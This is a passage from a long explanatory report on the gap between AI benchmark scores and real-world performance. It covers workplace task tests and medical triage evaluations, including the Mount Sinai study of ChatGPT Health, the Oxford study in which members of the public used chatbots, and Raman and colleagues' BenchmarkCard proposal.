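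Poor testing conditions caused some of the early RLI failures, but probably not most. According to Brand and Burnham, the team had extended the time limit and added software before it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored about 4%.

An architecture firm and an insurance office could therefore draw opposite conclusions about GPT-5.2, and both could be right. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much of all work a model can do, because the RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and GDPval has five published tasks for each occupation, regardless of how many people work in it.

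### No client to question

Both tests give the model everything it needs at the start. Professionals rated 89% of the published GDPval tasks as well specified. In a real office, the account manager might get an email that just says "can you quote for the usual neonatal kit?" and have to find out what the client ordered last time.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this problem by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. It still couldn't ask anyone for the missing details, so the experiment measured how well it guessed them.

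The RLI doesn't fill this gap. Its standard of success refers to a client, but it excludes projects that require direct contact with one, such as tutoring. In the bathroom project, an agent can't ask whether the client would give up the bath for a larger shower. A freelancer who asked would avoid wasting a day, but neither test scores that skill.

Other evaluations suggest that models have become fairly good at asking clarifying questions but do not yet do so dependably. HiL-Bench, another Scale Labs test, measures whether agents notice missing information and ask useful questions about it. In October 2026, the top model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3.

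Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, where the models have to gather context for themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch is one small research organisation, so the sample is narrow, but its staff know what they would have accepted from a colleague, which an outside grader can only estimate.

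### When one loss is a disaster

A win-or-tie rate counts every loss equally, whether a price quote lost because it used an ugly font or because it offered a hospital unsafe equipment.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. In 23% of the ratings, the second professional thought the model's work was better than the human's, and in the remaining 48%, they judged it acceptable but weaker.

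If these shares hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about 82% of its deliverables would have been usable, more than twice its win rate of 39%. But nearly 2%, or about one in 55, would have been catastrophic, which the win rate also doesn't show. Newer models may well produce catastrophic deliverables less often.

Such errors can cancel the savings from using a model. By the paper's estimates, having GPT-5 try each task first would cut the average cost from $361 to about $306, a saving of $55. If reviewers catch nine out of ten catastrophic deliverables, one gets through in roughly every 550 tasks, over which the employer saves about $30,000. If that mistake costs more than $30,000, the employer would have been better off without the model. A shipment of unsuitable hospital equipment could easily cost that much, while a rude email to a customer probably wouldn't. The researchers acknowledge that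 their savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Reporting catastrophic errors separately would help, but 220 tasks are too few to find the rarest ones. If a model makes a catastrophic error once in 1,000 tasks, there is about an 80% chance that it will make none in a single run through the published set. A company that handles 50,000 such tasks a year would see about 50 of these errors.

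## Doctor-written emergencies put to a consumer health chatbot

Advice about how urgently to seek care can be wrong in two ways. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, such as an appointment in two days for someone who should be in an emergency department. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care than necessary, which wastes time and money. A triage test should count the two errors separately because under-triage can kill the patient.

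ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, is a real product much like the hypothetical triage chatbot. OpenAI said that it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). But Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that OpenAI's launch announcement also mentioned recommending "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". If a product's purpose includes its maker's promotional claims, as it does under the EU definition, it is fair to test advice about urgency. The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, ran their test two to four days after the launch and published it in Nature Medicine in February.

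### How the doctors built the test

The researchers wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gives only symptoms and history, and the other adds measurements such as laboratory results. In one case, a 36-year-old with asthma is still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times. The longer version adds a slightly low blood oxygen level and a slightly raised carbon dioxide level.

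One researcher collected the relevant guidelines for each case, and three physicians on the team independently chose the right level of urgency. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), though they had all read the same guidelines. They set a single correct level for half of the 60 vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest, the "edge cases", which included a suspected blood clot in a deep vein.

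Each vignette then went to the chatbot in 16 forms, which combined four yes-or-no choices:

- whether the patient is Black or white
- whether the patient is a man or a woman
- whether the message includes a misleading opinion, such as a friend saying that it's nothing serious
- whether the patient has trouble getting care, for example because of insurance or transport

That made 960 answers, each from a new conversation. The researchers prompted the chatbot for an explanation, one of four levels of urgency and a confidence rating. Because two forms of a vignette can differ by a single detail, they could check whether that detail changed the advice, which an accuracy figure for one fixed set of questions can't show.

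### Errors by level of urgency

The chatbot chose the correct level in 66% of the 480 answers that had only one. The table breaks this down.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to an emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

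The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%), each time recommending that they see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 83 of its 128 answers about people who could stay at home (64.8%), mostly by one level, and never sent these patients to an emergency department. The overall score of 66% would be a poor guide to safety, because a chatbot that missed every emergency and got everything else right would have scored 87%.

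Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot leans towards the middle of the scale, but their counts only partly support this. Their comparison by race implies about 35 under-triaged answers in total, 33 of which were emergencies. Nearly all of the 37 errors on the 24–48-hour cases must therefore have been over-triage, where the chatbot chose the top level and sent people to an emergency department unnecessarily.

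The 51.6% also comes from only two patients, each in two versions. One is the patient with asthma, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The chatbot under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 answers, but the DKA patient in only 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it under-triaged the patient in none of 128 answers. Across all six emergencies, the rate was 17%. Neither 51.6% nor 17% estimates how often the chatbot would miss emergencies among its users, because that depends on which emergencies they have.

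Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but struggled when time mattered. In the asthma case, its response identified the carbon dioxide buildup, then reassured the patient that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure.

### What changed the advice

Misleading opinions made a difference only in the edge cases, where they increased the share of answers that moved to another level from 3.3% to 13.3%. The paper's abstract emphasises shifts towards less urgent care, but only 21 of the 40 shifts were in that direction, and some of the opinions were false alarms rather than reassurance. Of the 32 answers that shifted after a misleading opinion, 30 were still at a level the physicians accepted. A friend's reassurance therefore doesn't explain the missed emergencies.

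Race, sex and trouble getting care had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. In the DKA case with laboratory results, the chatbot under-triaged in four of eight answers for Black patients and one of eight for white patients. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The study's results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

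Measurements had larger effects, cutting over-triage of patients who could stay at home from 95% to 34%. With a negative strep test, for example, the chatbot could tell someone with a sore throat to stay at home. Measurements did not reduce under-triage of emergencies, and all five DKA errors came from the version with laboratory results. Most people at home don't have laboratory results, so the symptoms-only answers are closer to how the product is ordinarily used.

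### The suicide-risk banner

ChatGPT can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one vignette, a 27-year-old who has had suicidal thoughts for weeks says they have thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers to the symptoms-only version, but in none of the 16 after the researchers added normal blood results, which are irrelevant to the danger.

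The researchers then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Across all seven, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. It appeared in one of the six where the patient had a method in mind and three of the eight where the patient did not. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern inverted, and Nadkarni told Gizmodo that in real life, describing a method is a sign of more immediate danger. These numbers are small, so they are much stronger evidence that the banner is unreliable than that it works backwards.

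A reply without the banner could still address the danger. In the pills case, the chatbot always advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, one of the two levels the physicians accepted. The banner seems to belong to the system around the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed this failure.

The written replies of other chatbots have problems too. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao from September 2026, found that even the best of the three gave clinically unacceptable replies to more than one question in five. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies, and the chatbots reported high confidence in every one. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of rated answers overall, so a user could not have used the confidence ratings to spot the bad ones.

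### Did the answer format cause the errors?

OpenAI objected that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that in real conversations, follow-up questions from the user or the chatbot can change the assessment of risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a single level can't capture hedged advice. But they argue that their test was lenient, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as a separate study with members of the public found.

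Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection about format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't include ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work. The original prompt told the model to answer with a letter from A to D and not to ask clarifying questions. The team compared it with three alternatives: the original wording with a free-text answer, and a rewrite in a patient's own style with either a free-text or a one-letter answer. Two model graders converted the free-text answers into letters.

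The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency department in the four emergency vignettes. A range means that the two graders disagreed.

| Vignette | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's style, free text | Patient's style, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with laboratory results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
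| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **16.7%** | **35.4%** | **50.0%** | **20.8%** |

Letting the models answer freely made the measured result worse, though OpenAI's objection might suggest the opposite. But the answers were better than the rate suggests. For the symptoms-only DKA case, the models typically said that it looked like DKA and told the patient to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or couldn't be checked. The scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the graders often rated this advice as "within 24–48 hours". In one row of the table, one grader counted one emergency recommendation among six answers, and the other counted five among the same six.

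The format had the opposite effect in the team's earlier experiment with a different asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The first version of the paper argued that natural interaction improves performance, but the researchers dropped this as a general claim after the larger replication. Because the format can raise or lower the rate, there is no simple way to correct the 51.6% for it.

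Fraile Navarro and colleagues also dispute which answers should count as correct. The physician who audited their results did not think that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, necessarily needed an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the emergencies the chatbot missed. Without the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate falls to 16% (5 of 32), but one auditor's opinion is not enough to overrule three physicians working from guidelines. The format probably doesn't explain all of the asthma errors. In some of its explanations, ChatGPT Health described the attack as "not clearly life-threatening right now", which matches the triage level it chose.

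Neither study continued the conversation after the chatbot's first reply. In the replication, 60% of the free-text answers made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment. Until someone runs it, OpenAI's suggestion that follow-up questions would change the result is plausible but unproven. The test should also include patients who stop after the first reply, because advice that depends on a glucose reading is of little help if the patient doesn't take the reading.

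Nadkarni told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. But the original study had no baseline, so it can't show whether the chatbot misses more emergencies than a web search would.

### Newer models and a pass mark set in advance

ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini when the researchers tested it. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that by June 2026 the default model in free ChatGPT was GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI said performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a wider US launch of the health product that began in July. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Mount Sinai test on that product.

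Under-triage rates were much lower in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test of newer models on 150 respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases but 8% of the 50 high-risk ones. The corresponding rates were 9.3% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 22% for Grok 4.1. The questions differ from Mount Sinai's, so the lower rates don't show how much the models improved.

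Judging whether these rates are acceptable requires a limit on under-triage. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* sets limits in advance for an assistant called PHA. For urgent cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for PHA's under-triage rate had to be below 5%. With 406 urgent cases, that allows about 11 errors, and PHA made 28 (6.9%). PHA also failed to meet the limit for less urgent cases, but it was well within the lenient 30% limit for over-triage.

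### Questions about children's vision and attention

A reply can recommend the right kind of care and still contain dangerous advice, so counting correct triage levels isn't enough to detect it. A study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research measured both, using caregivers' questions about children's vision problems and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The two conditions can be hard to tell apart, since a child who can't see the board may seem inattentive. Yesil (2026) summarises the study in *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots*.

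The researchers screened ten model families with 200 questions and kept the best four models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Two clinicians then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

| Stage | Correct care pathway | Safety failures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 477 of 480 (99.4%) | 8 of 480 (1.7%) |
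| Complex scenarios | 339 of 360 (94.2%) | 13 of 360 (3.6%) |

On the standard questions, only three answers had the wrong pathway but eight were unsafe, so at least five recommended the right care and also failed on safety. For example, a reply might correctly tell a parent to book an eye test but agree that the child can stop taking ADHD medication in the meantime. (This example is hypothetical, but Yesil lists agreeing with a parent's plan to change medication among the risks.)

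All eight failures on the standard questions came from two groups of related prompts, and all 13 in the complex scenarios came from two base scenarios. In the Mount Sinai test, 28 of the 33 missed emergencies likewise came from one asthma patient. A parent's risk therefore depends on the question. Most questions produced no failures, but a parent who asks one that did may face a risk much higher than the 1.7% failure rate.

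The wording of a question also seems to matter. Prompts designed to invite risky advice led to failures in 9 of 120 answers (7.5%). If those 120 are part of the 360 complex answers, the rate for the rest was 4 in 240 (1.7%). The study had too few groups of failures to show reliably which of the four models was safest. Its results are more useful to a developer, who can add safeguards for questions about changing a child's medication and then test those safeguards with new wordings.

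## Ten medical scenarios tried with members of the public

Some users of the hypothetical triage chatbot left out important facts, and some didn't follow good advice. A test that grades a model's reply to a finished vignette can't detect either problem. Researchers at the University of Oxford therefore gave ten doctor-written scenarios to 1,298 members of the public and scored what those people decided. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who used their usual sources, and were worse at naming what might be wrong.

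### How the study worked

The scenarios cover ten common conditions, from a cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best level of care, on a five-point scale: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each patient might have. A condition counted as relevant if any of the four had named it.

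In one scenario, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain. The text also describes his studies and medical history, most of which is irrelevant, so participants had to work out what was worth mentioning.

UK adults took part online between August and October 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. This gave the study a baseline, which the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health lacked.

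Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 answers per group. In each answer, participants named the service they thought the patient needed and the medical conditions they considered relevant. The conditions were marked correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

### What people achieved with and without a chatbot

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%.

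The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If chatbot users succeeded about a third of the time, their odds were 1 to 2, or 0.5. Multiplying by 1.76 gives 0.88, which corresponds to a success rate of about 47% in the control group.

None of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group on dispositions. With 600 answers per group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

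The gap between the model alone and the model with a person is about 61 points for naming a condition but only 12 for choosing a disposition, largely because the models weren't very good at choosing dispositions on their own. For a patient, the disposition usually matters more. Someone who calls an ambulance for a sudden headache caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage gets the right care without knowing the name of the condition.

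The table compares the models. Its fourth column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions in a participant's answer.

| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions per answer | Model alone picks the right disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 | 48.8% |
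| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 | 55.5% |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 | – |

Of the three models, Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions on its own and the best at naming them in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences are within the margin of error. Still, a company choosing a model by its solo score would have learned little about which one helped users most.

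User satisfaction would also have been a poor measure of whether the model helped. After the study, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, though they had done no better.

### Where the information was lost

Some participants never gave the model all the necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with only part of this information. In seven of the 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

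In one conversation about the gallstones scenario, the participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. Gallstone pain typically comes in attacks in the upper right of the abdomen, so the missing details would have pointed to gallstones.

Two participants described the student's headache to GPT-4o and got opposite advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes both conversations. One participant mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

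Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences". But "suddenly" matters to a doctor, because an abrupt onset is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The first reply was still poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and the model didn't ask how the headache had started.

The newspaper also says that about half of the mistakes appeared to be the user's fault. This goes too far, because the 16 conversations are the ones in which the user's first message was incomplete, whether or not they ended in a mistake. Doctors ask questions because patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter.

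More information was lost as it passed from the model back to the person. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

The models gave participants little help in choosing, and sometimes added wrong suggestions to an initially correct answer. One recommended that participants in the UK call part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. The participants' own habits also contributed. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could cause the symptoms, and one trusted the answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident". But some participants handled errors well. In a conversation about kidney stone pain, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the participant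 guided it back to the right answer.

### Whether exams or simulated patients could have predicted this

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the same problem. They first selected 236 MedQA questions that mention the conditions in the scenarios. For each scenario, they compared a model's score on the matching questions with how well people did using that model.

The exam scores were higher than people's results in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for naming conditions, and in 26 of 30 for dispositions. More importantly, the two were largely uncorrelated. In several combinations, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions and people scored below 20%. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because a few scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had only six, so one question could change the score by 17 percentage points.

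For the second check, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. Simulated users are popular substitutes for people because they are cheap and available in any number. GPT-4o consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

| | Model alone | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
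| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced some of the loss in naming conditions but none of the loss in choosing dispositions. It also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated users of GPT-4o scored 30 points higher for dispositions on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 10 points higher (a slope of 0.33, give or take 0.25, where good prediction would give a slope near 1). The slopes for the other two models were 0.31 and 0.20, with wider margins. For naming conditions, all three slopes were close to zero or slightly negative.

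The low slopes for dispositions partly reflect how uniform the simulated users were. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten got the disposition right or none did. Real people were much more mixed, so their scores couldn't vary as widely as the simulated ones, even if the simulation had ranked the scenarios correctly. The near-zero slopes for naming conditions are stronger evidence against the simulation.

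Studies of customer service suggest why simulated users are misleading. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most of the simulated customers volunteered everything relevant at the start, put up with the agent's errors and never got truly frustrated. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite words in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real people's. Telling the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the differences between them and real people, so better instructions can help a little.

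Simulated patients are still useful for finding failures. A chatbot that misses a haemorrhage when a cooperative patient describes every symptom will hardly do better with a person who forgets half of them. But passing such a test is much weaker evidence of how the chatbot will perform with real patients. The same limitation applies to the scripted-reply test that Fraile Navarro and colleagues want for triage chatbots, unless the scripts leave things out the way real patients do.

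### Splitting the gap into steps

The evaluation–deployment gap is the difference between a system's score in testing and its performance in use. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, argue that it comes from assumptions that hold in the test and fail in use. They write it as

R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

where R_B is performance on the benchmark, R_D is performance in deployment, and each Γ_a is the contribution of one assumption, a. In the Oxford study, R_B is the models' 95% for naming a relevant condition and R_D is the participants' 34%, so the contributions have to add up to −61 points.

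To estimate them, Raman and colleagues start from the benchmark and drop one assumption at a time:

| Who describes the symptoms | Form of the exchange | Who names the condition | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Single message | Model | 95% | |
| Participants | Single message | Model | 83% | −12 |
| Participants | Conversation | Model | 64% | −19 |
| Participants | Conversation | Participant | 34% | −30 |

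The first drop is to be expected when laypeople describe the symptoms. The second is more surprising, because a conversation gives people a chance to add what they forgot. Raman and colleagues don't explain it, but people's follow-up questions may have led the models away from the right answer, as a question about stress might.

The first two assumptions are what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which concern whether the test's conversations resemble those in actual use. Researchers can check them by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the test's. The third, that the person will accept the model's answer, is an outcome assumption, which concerns whether the test's measure of success matches the result that matters. Researchers can't check it from the conversation alone, so they have to observe what people do afterwards. Another outcome assumption is that a proxy,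 such as health workers' opinion of an AI tool, reflects better care.

By this count, task assumptions account for 31 points of the gap and outcome assumptions for 30. A benchmark built from patients' own conversations would have given a score of 64%, 30 points above what people achieved. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could have closed only about half of the gap.

### Why the order of the steps matters

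The size of each contribution depends on which assumption the researchers drop first. Suppose they had first released the doctors' text to the model a few sentences at a time, and success had fallen from 95% to 90%. Conversation would then account for 5 points of the same 31-point drop, and the switch to participants' descriptions for the other 26.

The even split between task and outcome assumptions depends on which is counted first. People named a relevant condition about 53% as often as the models did in conversation (34 divided by 64). If that ratio also held when the model had the doctors' full description, people would name a relevant condition about 50% of the time. Counting people's decisions first would therefore attribute 45 points of the gap to them and only 16 to the two task assumptions.

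Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters and offer the numbers as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first. Their order makes sense for designing a benchmark, because a benchmark can reproduce patients' conversations but not their decisions. A developer deciding what to fix has no reason to prefer it. On these numbers, a chatbot that explained its answers better might gain much more if it also asked better questions.

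The 30 points for people's decisions are uncertain for other reasons. Bean and colleagues' figures for how often the models mentioned a relevant condition in conversation average 69%, not 64%, which would make the last step about 35 points. The last step also compares lists of different lengths. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average and people listed 1.33, so the models had more chances to include a relevant one.

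In a plain-language account, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) describe the 30 points as reflecting whether patients follow the model's advice. The data don't establish this, because participants were naming conditions on a form, and a person could follow the advice to call an ambulance and still fail this measure. For dispositions, which are closer to following advice, the whole gap was only about 12 points, and nobody has published a similar breakdown of it.

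### A card that states the assumptions

Raman and colleagues propose that the makers of a benchmark publish a BenchmarkCard, a short document listing the test's assumptions. Anyone considering a model then checks each assumption against their own setting. The table is a shortened version of the card Raman and colleagues filled in for the test in which the Oxford scenarios are given directly to a model.

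| Question | Type of assumption | In the benchmark | When patients use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | – | Measuring how well a model identifies conditions and dispositions | Patients consult the model as a medical assistant |
| Who created the examples? | Task | Seven experienced doctors | Doesn't hold: patients write their own |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Holds in part: patients may omit or misreport things |
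| Is there one message or a conversation? | Task | One message | Doesn't hold: people go back and forth |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | Doesn't hold: the patient decides |
| What does the test measure? | Outcome | How often the model is right | Doesn't hold: the result also depends on what the patient does |

A card like this takes minutes to read and would stop a hospital from treating 95% as a forecast. The Mount Sinai test would get a similar card, since doctors wrote its vignettes and ChatGPT Health's first reply counted as the result. But none of the six questions covers how well people do without the model. A chatbot could satisfy every assumption on the card and still be no better than the NHS website. Raman and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards change how people choose or deploy models.

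The card is the first stage of a longer procedure. Developers next collect a sample of real conversations and measure how much performance drops. Once the drop is small enough, they study how people act on the model's answers, with a randomized trial if necessary. Raman and colleagues answer the possible objection that this costs too much by saying that checking the task assumptions takes only a few samples from real use. A few samples can reveal a large drop but not a small one, since even 100 conversations with an 83% success rate leave a margin of error of about 7 points. Testing with people can also be fairly cheap. In the Oxford study, payments to participants came to roughly £3,000, at £2.25 each, though the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost far more.

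### Acted symptoms and old models

The participants weren't ill. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone with real stomach pain can say where it hurts without remembering a text, and can answer questions that the scenario's author didn't foresee. They also have far more reason to take care than a participant paid £2.25. But a frightened person in pain may write a worse description than a calm volunteer. The study therefore can't show whether real patients would do better or worse, and Raman and colleagues go too far in calling its 34% "deployment performance". Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting participants at risk, and recommend more realistic tests only once models succeed on these.

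Acting is less of a problem for the comparison with the control group, because they were acting too. It could still distort the result if chatbots rely more on details that only a real patient can supply.

The other main objection is that the models are old. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had since phased out the version of GPT-4o in the study, and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, which could reduce the first kind of loss. Today's models would almost certainly do better when given the scenarios directly, particularly on dispositions. But GPT-4o and Llama 3 already named a relevant condition about 95% and 99% of the time, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain why their users did so poorly at identifying conditions.

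The baseline has changed as well. AI summaries in search results were still uncommon when the researchers collected their data. A control group in late 2026 would see them in many ordinary searches, so a new study would partly compare one way of using AI with another.

### Newer studies with real users

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested what happens when a chatbot asks the questions. In the study, 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their own symptoms with one of five versions of the chatbot, assigned at random. The basic version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with minimal instructions, let the user lead the conversation. The other four had instructions to draw out more information by asking either standard medical questions or questions the model chose.

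The researchers checked whether the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant later reported getting from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the basic one. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement from interviewing is good evidence that real patients, like the Oxford volunteers, leave out information that a chatbot could get by asking.

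Only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a clinician's diagnosis, and they may have misreported it. The study also scored the chatbot's list, not what people did after reading it. It therefore addresses what Raman and colleagues call the task assumptions but does not test the outcome assumption.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect on people. It covered 866 conversations between a chatbot and 802 adults preparing for a doctor's appointment. Some participants used a plain chatbot and others used one that guided them through a series of steps, both built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In surveys afterwards, participants reported feeling prepared in 73.8% of responses from the guided group and 57.0% of those from the plain group.

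Clinicians also rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive, but their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings. A developer who relied on expert ratings alone would therefore miss much of what patients thought. Feeling prepared is only a proxy for a better appointment, as the Oxford participants' enthusiasm for GPT-4o suggests. The study had no group without a chatbot, and participants completed surveys after only about half of the conversations.

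A third study, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), examined questions people had asked ChatGPT on their own, without a task from a researcher. It analysed 15,555 health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 21% to 26% of them as high-risk, depending on the country. When the grader also saw what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. For example, advice about fasting or lifting weights may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. Single-message vignettes can't capture errors that depend on earlier conversations.

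The share of high-risk conversations rose with each generation of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. This doesn't necessarily mean the advice got worse, because people may have brought harder problems to newer models as they came to trust them. Each conversation also received the score of its worst message, so longer conversations had more chances to be rated high-risk. One of the researchers read a sample of the high-risk conversations and found a specific problem in every one, but no clinician checked the ratings. The ratings measure only the risk in the advice, since nobody knows what the users did with it.

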